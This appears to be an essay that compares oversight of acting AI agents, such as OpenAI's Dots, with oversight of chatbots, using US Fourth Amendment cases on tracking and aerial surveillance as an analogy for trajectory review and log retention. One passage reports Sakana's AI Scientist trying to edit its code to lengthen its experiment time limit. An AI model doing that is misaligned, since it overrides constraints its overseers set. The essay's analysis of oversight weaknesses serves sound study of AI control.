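# Overseeing AI agents that act and move across systems, compared with models that only answer questions

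## Answering questions, taking actions, and the law of searches

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is how people learn what an AI system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. Many oversight methods were developed for chatbots, where a person types a question, the model returns text, and the person reads it and decides what to do. A static model is one that only answers prompts, has no tools, and cannot act outside the conversation.

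Companies now also sell agents. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, and uses the result to choose the next action. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented a system that could navigate websites, filter the results and ask the user to log in when necessary. By December 2026 OpenAI was offering personal agents called Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets them access.

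United States courts faced a similar shift when police surveillance moved from fixed cameras to aircraft, GPS devices and phone records. Judges had to decide whether rules for an officer who looks at one place at one time still made sense for a device that tracks a person everywhere. How much their answers help with overseeing agents depends on what an agent does and what the law of searches protects.

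### One trip, arranged twice

Suppose a woman has to attend a conference in Lisbon in May and asks a static model to arrange the trip. The model cannot arrange anything. It writes an itinerary, with a morning flight, a hotel near the venue and a free afternoon at the end. She reads it, notices that the model has put the conference a day early, and corrects the date. Nothing outside the conversation has changed. Her reading is an output check: inspection of a model's answer, by a person or a filter, before anyone acts on it. (A filter here is software that scans the text for forbidden material.)

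Now she gives the same request to an agent. This is an ordinary use, and travel arrangements were among the tasks OpenAI advertised when it launched dots in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. The agent searches her email for the invitation and takes the dates from it. It checks her calendar to see when she must be home. It compares fares on several sites, logs into her airline account, pays with a saved card and writes to the hotel about a late arrival. Then it tells her the trip is booked. If it took the dates from an old message about last year's conference, it has already bought the wrong ticket by the time she reads its report.

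Tool access made the difference, meaning the permissions and software connections that let a model browse, run code, read files, send messages or spend money. This access tends to grow. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, describes a Dot that started with only its own virtual computer in the cloud and asked for permission whenever a task needed more, including access to the user's own Mac. Voorhees found the requests well paced and unobtrusive, which is good design but can also lead a user to give an agent a great deal of access. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, lists emails, logins and calendar events among the things Dot and its Meta rival can access. Some tools carry more risk than others. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* lists terminal access, the ability to type commands directly into a computer, among the new risks for which the company added safeguards.

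Tool access gives an agent mobility, the ability to pass from one account, system or organisation to another. On the Lisbon errand, the agent passed through a mail provider, a calendar, several travel sites, an airline and a payment company. The model can stay on the same servers throughout while it logs in to other systems and sends them requests. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its actions and observations during a task. Here it runs from the first email search to the message to the hotel, including any wrong turns that the agent leaves out of its final report.

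Researchers distinguish agents from models that only answer questions in similar ways. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, list five features of an agent: it plans, calls external tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each, changes things outside itself, and adjusts to the results. They treat tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a standalone language model. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, focus more on what the user gives up. Someone who tells an agent to arrange a trip delegates discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides how to pursue the goal. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap". The Lisbon mistake could have occurred in the plan (trusting the first invitation in the inbox) or in the execution (opening the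 wrong message), and the final report would look the same either way.

### Four assumptions behind the output check

Oversight of models that only answer questions rests on four assumptions: that testing a model with prompts predicts how it will behave in use, that a person or filter sees the output before it has effects, that one provider sees the whole exchange, and that any harm lies in the content of the answer. None of these was ever exactly true, even of chatbots, since people sometimes act on answers they have barely read, for instance. All four are less reliable for agents, though not equally so.

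Developers test a model by sending it prompts, grading the replies and inferring how it will behave with customers. This inference is reasonable for a static model, which takes in text and produces text in both testing and use. An agent's later choices, however, depend on what it encounters as it works. Passi and Singh cite the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its testers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments ran over, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to make the experiments faster. A question-and-answer test has no such limit for a model to edit, but testers can build one in, so the problem is with tests made only of prompts and perhaps not with testing in general.

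Agents more obviously challenge the idea that someone sees the output before it has effects, because they are built to act. Developers have tried to preserve this check with permission prompts. According to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*, that agent at launch asked before taking consequential actions, required active supervision for tasks such as sending an email, and refused high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. Passi and Singh doubt that such controls amount to oversight by themselves. A user who must review every action gets little benefit from having an agent, and a pause button doesn't help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. They add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than a poor one, because its user grows complacent. The traveller who approves a payment screen with the right price but the wrong week has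 formally checked the output but missed the error.

With a simple chatbot, the question and the answer both pass through one company's systems, so that company can examine the whole conversation for signs of misuse. The Lisbon errand leaves traces in several companies' systems. The airline sees a customer log in and buy a ticket, the payment company sees a charge, and the mail provider sees someone searching an inbox. The company that runs the agent may see most of this. But Nannini and colleagues point out that the agent and the underlying model may have different providers, which are separate legal entities with different obligations, so even their part of the record can be split. How much any one company can examine therefore depends on who built each part of the system.

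Content filtering also relies on harm appearing in the text. Filters look for dangerous instructions or abuse, for example, but the whole Lisbon trajectory may contain no sentence that a filter would flag, because the harm is the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. Passi and Singh worry about consequences of this kind, such as altered data, deleted files and misallocated resources. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal treatment depends on the field it works in, the external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. Most agents share roughly the same internal design, yet one that ranks job applicants raises more serious questions than one that drafts advertising copy. Nannini and colleagues also report that earlier legal scholarship found a similar tension in the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems but presupposes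 fairly static risks and fixed roles.

### What counts as a search

The Fourth Amendment to the United States Constitution forbids the government from unreasonably searching or seizing people or their "houses, papers, and effects". In this body of law, a search is a government intrusion on a protected interest. Police who search for evidence generally need a warrant from a neutral magistrate. The magistrate may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and the warrant must set out the scope of the search with some precision. The Amendment requires none of this if the police did not conduct a search or seizure, so much of the litigation over surveillance is about whether a search took place.

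Early Fourth Amendment cases asked whether officers had physically intruded on private property, as Justice Elena Kagan recounts in the Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The Court broadened that question in 1967 in *Katz v. United States*, excerpted by the National Constitution Center. Federal agents suspected Charles Katz of telephoning gambling information to clients in other states, so they attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded his end of the calls. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places." The government had pointed out that the booth was partly glass, so anyone could see Katz inside, but Stewart replied that Katz had shut out "the uninvited ear". He added that it made no constitutional difference whether the device had penetrated the wall.

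The test courts use comes from Justice John Harlan's separate opinion in the same case. A person must actually expect privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable. Lawyers call this the reasonable expectation of privacy, and an official who intrudes on it generally conducts a search.

Critics have attacked the test from the beginning. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the Amendment's words refer to tangible things, that nobody can seize a conversation, and that no warrant can describe a conversation that has not yet happened. Nearly sixty years later Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not with its reasoning, complained that nobody knows whether the test concerns the privacy people do expect or the privacy they ought to expect, and that judges are poorly placed to decide either. The majority kept the test anyway.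 It is a set of guideposts, so it provides no threshold or formula that could be applied to AI.

Two doctrines limit what *Katz* protects. Under the public-view doctrine, observing what is exposed to the public is ordinarily not a search. Kerr (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, reads much of the case law as distinguishing outside from inside. On this reading, an officer may look at the exterior of a house or watch a public street without conducting a search, but squeezing a duffle bag to learn what it holds is a search. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The Supreme Court applied it in 1976 to a customer's cheques and deposit slips held by a bank, and in 1979 to the numbers a telephone subscriber had dialled, reasoning that people who reveal information to a company take the risk that the company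 will pass it on. The Court has since refused to extend the doctrine to phone location records, and UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says its future is in serious doubt for digital information in general.

Under the mosaic theory, many observations that are each lawful alone can together amount to a search. For example, Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, says that following someone's car for three minutes might need no warrant, while following it for three months might. Courts traditionally assessed each act separately. If an officer moved a stereo to see its serial number and then wrote the number down, a court would ask whether each of those acts was a search. Kerr, who named the theory after a federal appeals court applied it to 28 days of GPS tracking, calls the older method the sequential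 approach and wants to keep it. Under a mosaic theory, judges would have to decide how long is too long, which kinds of surveillance count, and whether to add together the work of different officers and investigations. Kerr argues that the technology would be obsolete by the time they had answers, and he would prefer courts to rule that certain steps are always searches. Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the Court may now have ended the theory in practice, since it found a search in only two hours of location data.

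The legal dispute has a close counterpart in AI. An output check is sequential because it judges one answer at a time. Reading an agent's trajectory is closer to the mosaic method, which considers a series of actions as a whole. An agent booking a trip might search an inbox, open a calendar and log into an airline account. Each step is normal for that task, and a reviewer might see a problem only by considering them together. The reviewer also faces the difficulties Kerr raised, such as how many steps to consider as a unit and whether to include what a second agent did for the same user.

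### Two ways to read the comparison

An agent may resemble the surveillance device. To book the Lisbon trip, the software went through correspondence from people who never agreed to this, and a calendar that shows whom the traveller meets and when. On this reading, the law should protect the person the agent gathers data about, and the mosaic theory's concern that scattered facts become revealing once collected applies with little change.

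Or the agent may resemble a car that police are trying to follow. As it passes from system to system, each organisation records only its own part of the route, much as a fixed camera records a car going by. The airline can see a valid login but not the mistaken email that led to it. On this reading, the overseer is in the position of the police and needs some way to combine the separate records.

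The legal cases do not fit either reading neatly. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. If a company's agent reads a customer's inbox, or an employer records every action its agents take, that is not a search in the constitutional sense, however intrusive it is, though other laws may still apply. The Amendment becomes relevant when the police demand such records from the company. The holding in *Chatrie* concerns phone location data, so it does not settle how the Amendment would apply to an agent's log. Stevens & Lee note that Justice Samuel Alito asked in dissent where the boundary of the third-party doctrine now lies.

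The Fourth Amendment and AI oversight also have different purposes, which matters most if the agent is the thing to be followed. The Supreme Court has long described the amendment's aim as placing obstacles in the way of "a too permeating police surveillance," whereas AI oversight seeks to give the watcher a better view. The *Chatrie* majority was alarmed that police could reconstruct anyone's past movements at the click of a button, but someone investigating the Lisbon booking would want that power over the agent. The decisions therefore show well how much more a continuous record reveals than scattered observations do, but they offer little guidance on whether an overseer should keep one.

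An overseer also cannot just reverse the courts' conclusions and record everything. A complete log of the Lisbon errand would show which emails the agent opened, what they said, where the traveller is going and how she paid. The agent has no constitutional right to go unwatched, but the log also records the traveller's life and the people who wrote to her.

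## From car beepers to phone location records

In 1983 the Supreme Court decided that police officers who followed a car using a hidden radio transmitter had not conducted a search. In June 2026 it decided that officers who obtained two hours of a man's phone location records had conducted one. The Court never overruled the first decision. It came to regard the newer devices as different in kind, though the justices have never fully agreed on what the difference is.

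### Beepers on the road and in the house

A beeper was a transmitter that showed officers in a nearby car which direction to drive. Its signal carried two to four miles, according to Bankston and Soltani's *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014), so the police still had to follow it themselves. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers arranged for a suspect to buy a container of chloroform with a beeper inside. They followed it for some hours from Minnesota into Wisconsin and traced it to a cabin.

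The Court held that this was not a search. The car had been in plain view on public roads, where a driver has no reasonable expectation of privacy. The defendant warned that such a ruling would let the police watch any citizen around the clock. The justices replied that if such surveillance ever occurred, "different constitutional principles" might apply, and later majority opinions emphasized that remark.

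A year later, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), the police monitored a beeper inside a private house, and this time the Court held that the monitoring was a search. The signal could reveal whether an object or a person was in the home at a given moment, which nobody could have seen from the street. The Court based its decision on where the monitoring took place, regardless of how long it lasted. It therefore excluded the location information from the private part of the journey and let prosecutors use the rest.

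After these two cases, an officer could tell from a map how the rule applied, but the rule did not protect against what the police might learn from a very long series of observations in public.

### Twenty-eight days of GPS

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked the car for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search, but for different reasons. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the fact that investigators had physically attached the device to someone else's property. That reasoning settled the case but was little help in later cases where police tracked people without touching their property.

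Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the month of monitoring mattered more than attaching the device. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". A four-week tail would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have tried it only in an unusually important case. People could therefore reasonably expect that nobody was recording every movement of their cars. Alito concluded that the tracking became a search before the four weeks were up, but he did not say when, and he allowed that the answer might differ for extraordinary crimes.

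Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Scalia's opinion but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking. She asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements in a way that lets it learn their politics, religion and sexual habits more or less at will. Five justices had now accepted, in separate opinions, the mosaic theory's claim that a person can have a privacy interest in the sum of her public movements, even though anyone could have seen each of them. Scalia's majority opinion was sceptical of the theory.

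### What an hour of tracking costs

Alito's argument depended on cost, but he gave no figures. Bankston and Soltani calculated some, pricing an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and adding fuel and service fees. They left out the cost of buying equipment and later analyzing the data.

| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert tail with five cars | $275 | $275 |
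| One car and a beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone tracking through AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 |
| Phone tracking through Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 |

The phone companies' fees date from 2009, so the exact amounts are no longer current, but the differences between methods are too large for this to matter much. A beeper cuts the team from five agents to two. A GPS device needs agents only to install and remove it, and tracking through a phone company needs none in the field. Over 28 days, the five-car tail costs $184,800 and the GPS device $240. The FBI lost this saving in many cases after *Jones*, when it had to replace GPS devices with teams of six to eight agents.

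Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. The rule fits the decisions well, since GPS meets the threshold and beepers do not. It also relies on facts a court can check rather than guesses about what the public expects. They admit the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

Their figures also give odd results for short periods. Two hours of GPS tracking would still cost $240, because installation takes the same labour however long the device stays on the car. Two hours with a beeper would cost about $410, so the tenfold gap disappears. At least for GPS, the cost test therefore reintroduces a distinction between long and short tracking.

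### Carpenter and the power to look back

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies of Radio Shack stores obtained the phone records of a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The records showed which cell towers his phone had connected to, so the police did not have to follow him. One carrier handed over 127 days of records, and the order to the other covered seven. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be one.

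These records were cruder than GPS. They logged Carpenter's position about 101 times a day and placed him only within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court still thought them more intrusive, because people get out of their cars but keep their phones with them. The records therefore tracked Carpenter into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, which raised both the worry about private places in *Karo* and the worry about accumulation in *Jones*. The police could also get the records cheaply, at the click of a button.

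The carriers kept these records on all their customers, whether or not anyone suspected them, so the police could choose a suspect first and then find out where he had been. The GPS device in *Jones* recorded only where the car went after investigators attached it. A surveillance team could not have reconstructed a suspect's past movements at any price, so a comparison of hourly costs leaves out this advantage.

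The same distinction applies to supervising an agent. If the traveller in the Lisbon example starts logging only after she notices the wrong ticket, she can watch the agent's next booking but cannot reconstruct the one that went wrong. A record kept from the start is far more useful to her, and it is also the kind that most worried the Court.

In *Carpenter*, the government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, arguing that the suspect had lost any right to object because he had given his location to his phone company. The majority replied that a full chronicle of someone's movements reveals far more than the bank slips and dialled numbers in the older cases. It added that people do not really share this information by choice, since a phone creates it automatically and modern life is hard to manage without a phone. The majority called its decision narrow.

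### Nineteen phones near a credit union

*Chatrie v. United States* tested how narrow the *Carpenter* ruling was. On 20 May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage indicated that he had been talking on a phone, but the police could learn little else. They applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on the phones in a given area at a given time. They wanted the data to help them find a suspect, whereas the police in *Carpenter* already had one and wanted to trace his movements. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

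The warrant had three steps. First, Google had to provide the positions of all phones within 150 metres of the credit union, without names, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it. It found 19 users. The officers then selected nine of them and received two hours of movements for each, including those outside the 150-metre circle. Finally, they selected three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed towards a residential area straight afterwards.

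According to Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's concurring opinion, the officers first asked for the fuller data on all 19 users and shortened the list to nine only because Google insisted. Even then, the records of three of those nine showed trips to and from homes, a school and a hospital.

The data came from Location History, a service that more than 500 million Google users had switched on. It could locate a phone to within around 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. It recorded a position about every two minutes, or about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. A single day of Location History therefore contained slightly more readings than the whole week that the Court had protected in 2018, and a rule that counts only days would not account for this difference. The two hours at issue in *Chatrie* contained about sixty readings.

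### Why two hours was enough

The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little about a person's life. It relied on *Knotts*, where police following a car for hours did not count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, described this argument as a request for a grace period from the Fourth Amendment.

She gave several reasons for refusing. A single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defence lawyer can be very private, and a geofence lets the police see who visits such a place, or who attends a gun show or a political rally. The Court has also never required an intrusion to reach a certain size. An officer who opens a front door slightly and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz*, the phone booth case, lasted only 18 minutes.

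The short period also mattered less because the police had taken it from a complete record. With hindsight, they could look at exactly the hours they wanted, which Kagan saw more as a convenience for the government than a limit on its power. She distinguished *Knotts* because its beeper was rudimentary and its suspect had stayed on public roads.

The government weakened its case by conceding that tracking someone into a home, even for two hours, would "probably" be a search. It said this didn't matter because Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that whether something is a search cannot depend on what it finds. This is the hardest of her arguments to answer, because the police cannot know beforehand where a phone's records will lead, so they could not request only the hours when the phone was outside a home.

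Alito, now in dissent, pointed out that *Carpenter* had distinguished brief tracking from extended tracking. The circle centred on a credit union, which is a public place, and he considered any information about private places incidental. If the police did learn something about the inside of a home, a court could exclude that part, as in *Karo*. He did not deny that a limit in days would raise awkward questions, but he blamed *Carpenter* for them.

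### What clicking yes gives away

The government also argued that Location History was optional, even if carrying a phone may be unavoidable. Chatrie had switched it on, and only about a third of Google account holders had done the same. On this view, he had chosen to share his movements, so the third-party doctrine applied.

Kagan looked at how people came to make that choice. Google asked them repeatedly, when they opened an account, set up an Android phone or installed certain apps. It warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location, how precisely, or how the police might obtain it. Kagan also doubted that courts could apply a test based on popularity. The government suggested that the case would be much closer if 80 per cent of users had opted in, which would make a person's rights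 depend on how many other people chose the same feature.

Her broader objection was that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, so if opting in forfeited protection, very little on a phone would keep it. Sending an email, uploading a photo and adding a calendar entry are all deliberate acts that place private material on a company's servers.

Agents' permission prompts raise a similar problem. When a traveller clicks to let an agent into her inbox, her click is poor evidence of what she understood if the prompt did not explain how much the agent would read or keep. An overseer who treats the click as informed approval makes much the same mistake as the government did in *Chatrie*.

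Commentators disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine remains. Tokson describes it as "on life support" in *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court’s Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (Dorf on Law, 2026). The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (TeachPrivacy, 2026) identifies three situations in which it may no longer apply: when the data are an exhaustive record of someone's life, when sharing them is an indispensable part of daily life, and when people regard the data as their own. He sees a weakness in the second, since bank accounts and telephones were also indispensable in the 1970s and the Court did not protect their records.

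Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* more cautiously calls *Chatrie* a narrow, incremental step. That is the safer reading, since the holding covers phone location records and leaves the bank and telephone cases in place. But the Court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with those cases. Alito observed that card payments can also reveal visits to a psychiatrist or donations to a church, and he wondered how courts would classify location data from a service like Apple Pay. An agent's log would be similarly hard to classify. On the Lisbon errand, it would contain emails and calendar entries, which Kagan compared to location history, and a payment that resembles a bank record. The Court did not explain how to treat a single file containing both.

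### Six votes, two theories and three dissenters

Four other justices joined Kagan's opinion, giving it a majority of five. Gorsuch cast a sixth vote for the result because he considered the location records Chatrie's property. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", which he read as the founding-era term for personal property. Google's terms called the records the user's information and let Chatrie edit, export or delete them, and Virginia law treats computer data as a form of property. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie still owned the records after storing them with Google, just as a driver who hands car keys to a valet still owns the car.

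Relying on property rights would avoid guesswork about what society expects, but it has other problems. Alito thought that Chatrie could not own historical facts about where he had been, whatever rights he had in the files. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, the police could still have asked his proofreader whether he was at the credit union. Tokson adds in Dorf on Law that no authority directly establishes that users own such data. Property would also be an unreliable guide where a company's terms give users no right to edit or delete what it stores, as could easily happen with an agent's logs.

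Alito's dissent had two parts. He argued first that the Court should not have taken the case, because Google had since changed its system and Chatrie would almost certainly lose anyway. He then argued that no search had occurred, because the tracking was brief and centred on a public place, and Chatrie had volunteered the data. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the first part. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined much of the second. She wrote separately that she did not object to *Carpenter* or to the decision to hear the case, but thought that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in data about public movements that he had voluntarily disclosed.

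### The warrant nobody has ruled on

The police had a warrant, but the Supreme Court did not decide whether it was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. Chatrie argued that the first step amounted to a general warrant, the kind of unlimited authority to search that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. Google had to search the records of all its Location History users to find the phones in the circle. Just Security reports that he compared this to a warrant for every safe deposit box in a bank because one of them might hold contraband. If courts accept this argument, it would also threaten demands for records of every phone that used a particular tower, or of everyone who searched the web for a particular poison.

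Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled against the police on the later steps. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down the list". It gave no criteria and didn't require them to go back to the magistrate, so the officers decided whose movements and names to obtain. This objection is easier to satisfy than Chatrie's, since a magistrate could approve each step separately.

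That might not be much of a safeguard. In TeachPrivacy, Solove cites a study which found that judges eventually approved 98 per cent of warrant applications, with a median review time of three minutes. Chatrie himself may gain nothing, because courts usually admit evidence that officers gathered in good-faith reliance on a warrant. Carpenter lost on good-faith grounds after his victory.

Google has meanwhile removed much of the practical problem. Since July 2025 it has stored Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Other companies still collect location data. UNC School of Government gives the example of Starbucks, whose privacy notice sets no specific limit on how long it may keep the data. Google's change protects users more firmly than a warrant requirement does, because a company cannot give the police a central record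 it does not have. But the company also cannot use such a record to investigate what went wrong, which matters for agents.

### What became of the mosaic

Kerr's 2012 case against the mosaic theory raised questions well beyond how many days of tracking are too many. If a GPS device switches on for one hour a day over four weeks, has it tracked the car for 28 days or 28 hours? If the police follow someone for five days, give up, and return years later for another three, do the periods add up to eight days? And does a mosaic exist if the police collect a great deal of data but never combine it?

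Kerr also found three tests in the opinions that favoured the theory. Alito asked whether an investigation would surprise the public. Sotomayor asked whether it gave the government too much power to learn about private lives, and the appeals court asked whether the police had learned more than a stranger could have observed. Kerr particularly disliked relying on public expectations, since most people know little about police methods and may get their ideas from television. He also worried that a constitutional rule would discourage legislation. Congress had passed a financial privacy law in 1978 after the Court declined to protect bank records.

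Not all of the theory's defenders answered Kerr directly. He reports that one group of scholars wrote that solving such puzzles "is why we have judges", and that a group of law professors told the Court in *Jones* that judges already apply vague standards elsewhere. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin went further and drafted a statute with time limits such as 20 minutes and 48 hours. Kerr pointed out that this was a proposal for legislation, and that even Slobogin had not said how the constitutional theory should apply. The Cato Institute defended the underlying idea that technology can turn observation into a search by making easy what was once too laborious to attempt. Bankston and Soltani's tenfold test is the most serious attempt to make that idea measurable. Lower courts remained divided over the mosaic theory after *Carpenter*.

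*Chatrie* resembles the solution Kerr had recommended, since police access to phone location records now always counts as a search. Kagan even used some of his puzzles against the government, asking whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the morning's records, wait half an hour, and then request the afternoon's. Yet *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (Kerr, 2026) had supported the government. In Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s Orin Kerr on Court’s Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*, Kerr called the opinion surprising and said that people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home.

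For phone location, the Court has replaced a rule about the quantity of data with a rule about the kind of data. But quantity still explains why this kind of data is special. Gorsuch asked why two hours of digital tracking should be a search when an officer could tail Chatrie for the same two hours without conducting one. The majority's best answer is that the officer has only those two hours, while Google's database held everyone's movements for as long as the service had been running. The Court now considers how much the police could have taken. This fits poorly with *Karo*, where the justices said that a potential invasion of privacy is not a search, though in *Chatrie* the police did obtain the records.

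The new approach works less well where no database exists until the police start recording. In Dorf on Law, Tokson, who agrees with the result in *Chatrie*, compares an officer who photographs a house from the pavement, which is clearly lawful, with a hidden camera on a utility pole that films the same house for months. Both capture the outside of a building in public view, so a rule based on the kind of data would have to treat them alike. They differ only in duration, which Tokson expects the Court to need to consider again. Lower courts have already faced versions of this problem with aircraft and fixed roadside cameras.

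## Aircraft over Baltimore

In the 1980s the Supreme Court decided three cases about officials who observed private land from aircraft, and the government won all three. Each involved a brief flight over a single property. In 2020 the Baltimore police began photographing most of the city from the air once a second, and the federal courts had to decide whether the earlier rulings covered that too.

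### Looking over the fence

In September 1982 the police in Santa Clara, California, received an anonymous tip that a man was growing marijuana in his backyard. Two fences, the inner one ten feet high, hid the yard from the street. Officers flew over the house in a private plane at 1,000 feet and recognised the plants. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) that this was not a search. The yard was part of the curtilage, the area immediately around a home, which the law normally protects much like the home itself. But anyone flying past could have seen the same plants, so the Court found it unreasonable to expect privacy from above.

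Justice Lewis Powell wrote in dissent that air passengers get at most a "fleeting, anonymous, and nondiscriminating glimpse" of what is below. They would rarely connect what they saw with a particular person, whereas the police flew over specifically to inspect one man's yard. He also pointed out that many people build fences but few put roofs over their gardens.

On the same day, the Court decided *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan a second time, so the agency hired a photographer, who photographed it with a mapping camera from as low as 1,200 feet. When magnified, the pictures showed power lines half an inch thick. The Court again found no search, because it thought the open parts of a factory were more like a field than a garden. It noted that no home was nearby, that the pictures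 showed no identifiable faces, and that mapmakers commonly used such cameras. It said that using equipment the public could not generally get, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant.

*Ciraolo* left open how low the police could fly. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), an officer circled twice in a helicopter at 400 feet and saw marijuana through a greenhouse roof with two missing panels. Four justices sided with the police because any member of the public could legally have flown there. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supplied the fifth vote, but her reason was that the defendant had offered no evidence that the public rarely flew at that height. The four dissenters also thought that actual public use mattered more than flight regulations, so a majority of the Court rejected the idea that a legal altitude settles the question.

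O'Connor's test makes more sense than a rule borrowed from air-safety regulations, which have nothing to do with privacy. But under her test, the more people fly low over houses, the less privacy the people below can reasonably expect, even if they object to every flight. This matters much more now that hobbyists own drones than it did when flying low required a helicopter.

### A heat sensor in a parked car

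At 3:20 one morning in January 1992, a federal agent and a colleague spent a few minutes scanning Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, with a thermal imager from a car. The garage roof and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the house, which suggested the powerful lamps used to grow marijuana indoors. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that this was a search, although nobody had entered the house and the imager detected only heat leaving the building's outer surface.

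The agents were on a public street, where they had as much right to be as the officers in the plane over Santa Clara, but they used the imager to learn something about the inside of a home. Under Justice Antonin Scalia's rule, police conduct a search when they use technology to learn details of a home's interior that they could otherwise learn only by going in, at least if the technology "is not in general public use". That last condition has the same weakness as O'Connor's test, because protection could shrink as thermal cameras become common.

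The dissenters argued that the agents had only drawn inferences from heat on a wall. Scalia replied that even a radar device that could see through walls would produce images someone had to interpret, so surveillance could still be a search even if its results required inference. His answer mattered in Baltimore, where the raw images showed almost nothing.

### Thirty-two square miles every second

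Persistent Surveillance Systems, a contractor from Ohio, flew camera planes over Baltimore for the police in 2016. The public learned of it only months later, and the outcry ended the programme. The police tried again in 2020, after public presentations and with money from a private foundation. The planes flew for six months, until the end of October.

The Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) describes the system. The cameras took one image every second, each covering about 32 square miles. In good weather they covered about 90 per cent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day. A person or a car appeared as a one-pixel dot. The contract required this low resolution and banned night flights, though neither restriction was technically necessary.

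Between 15 and 25 analysts worked in two shifts, seven days a week, normally from stored images rather than live ones. When detectives asked about a murder, a shooting, an armed robbery or a carjacking, an analyst found the scene and followed the dots to and from it. The company aimed to deliver a first briefing within 18 hours. A fuller report could list where the people at the scene had been before and after the crime, whom they had met, and where those contacts had come from and gone.

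A dot in the aerial images did not show who a person was, so the police needed other information to identify them. The contract provided for linking the images to the city's street cameras, licence plate readers and gunshot detectors, and a report could include pictures from ground cameras that a suspect had passed. If sunset interrupted the tracking of a car, a plate reader might help analysts find it again the next day. The court also described a method that needed no extra equipment. Analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene to the house where it stayed, then look through earlier and later images for movements to and from that house.

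The activists who challenged the programme also relied on a 2013 study of phone records from about 1.5 million people, in which four randomly chosen location points were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. The court was too quick to consider it irrelevant that the data came from phones. A phone record ties every point to the same phone for months, but the aerial images had no such tag, and analysts could lose a person who walked into a building. The study shows how distinctive people's routines are once somebody has assembled them. The house and the plate reader are better evidence that the Baltimore police could assemble them.

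### Forty-five days, on paper

The police commissioner told city officials that unanalysed images would be deleted after 45 days. Auditors from New York University's Policing Project found that the company kept everything for the first three months, partly because of technical problems and partly because officers did not know the system well. After that, it kept a whole day's images indefinitely whenever detectives had made a request and the planes had recorded something relevant. Detectives made so many requests that the company kept the images from most days.

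By the end the police had more than 6.6 million images, covering 1,917 hours. In early 2021 the police and the company deleted most of them and kept 14.2 per cent, which related to about 200 cases.

A company that logs its agents' actions could easily make the same mistake. It might plan to keep logs for only 45 days, except those from any day on which something went wrong. With enough agents, something goes wrong every day, so the company would keep all its logs longer than 45 days.

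### What made access a search

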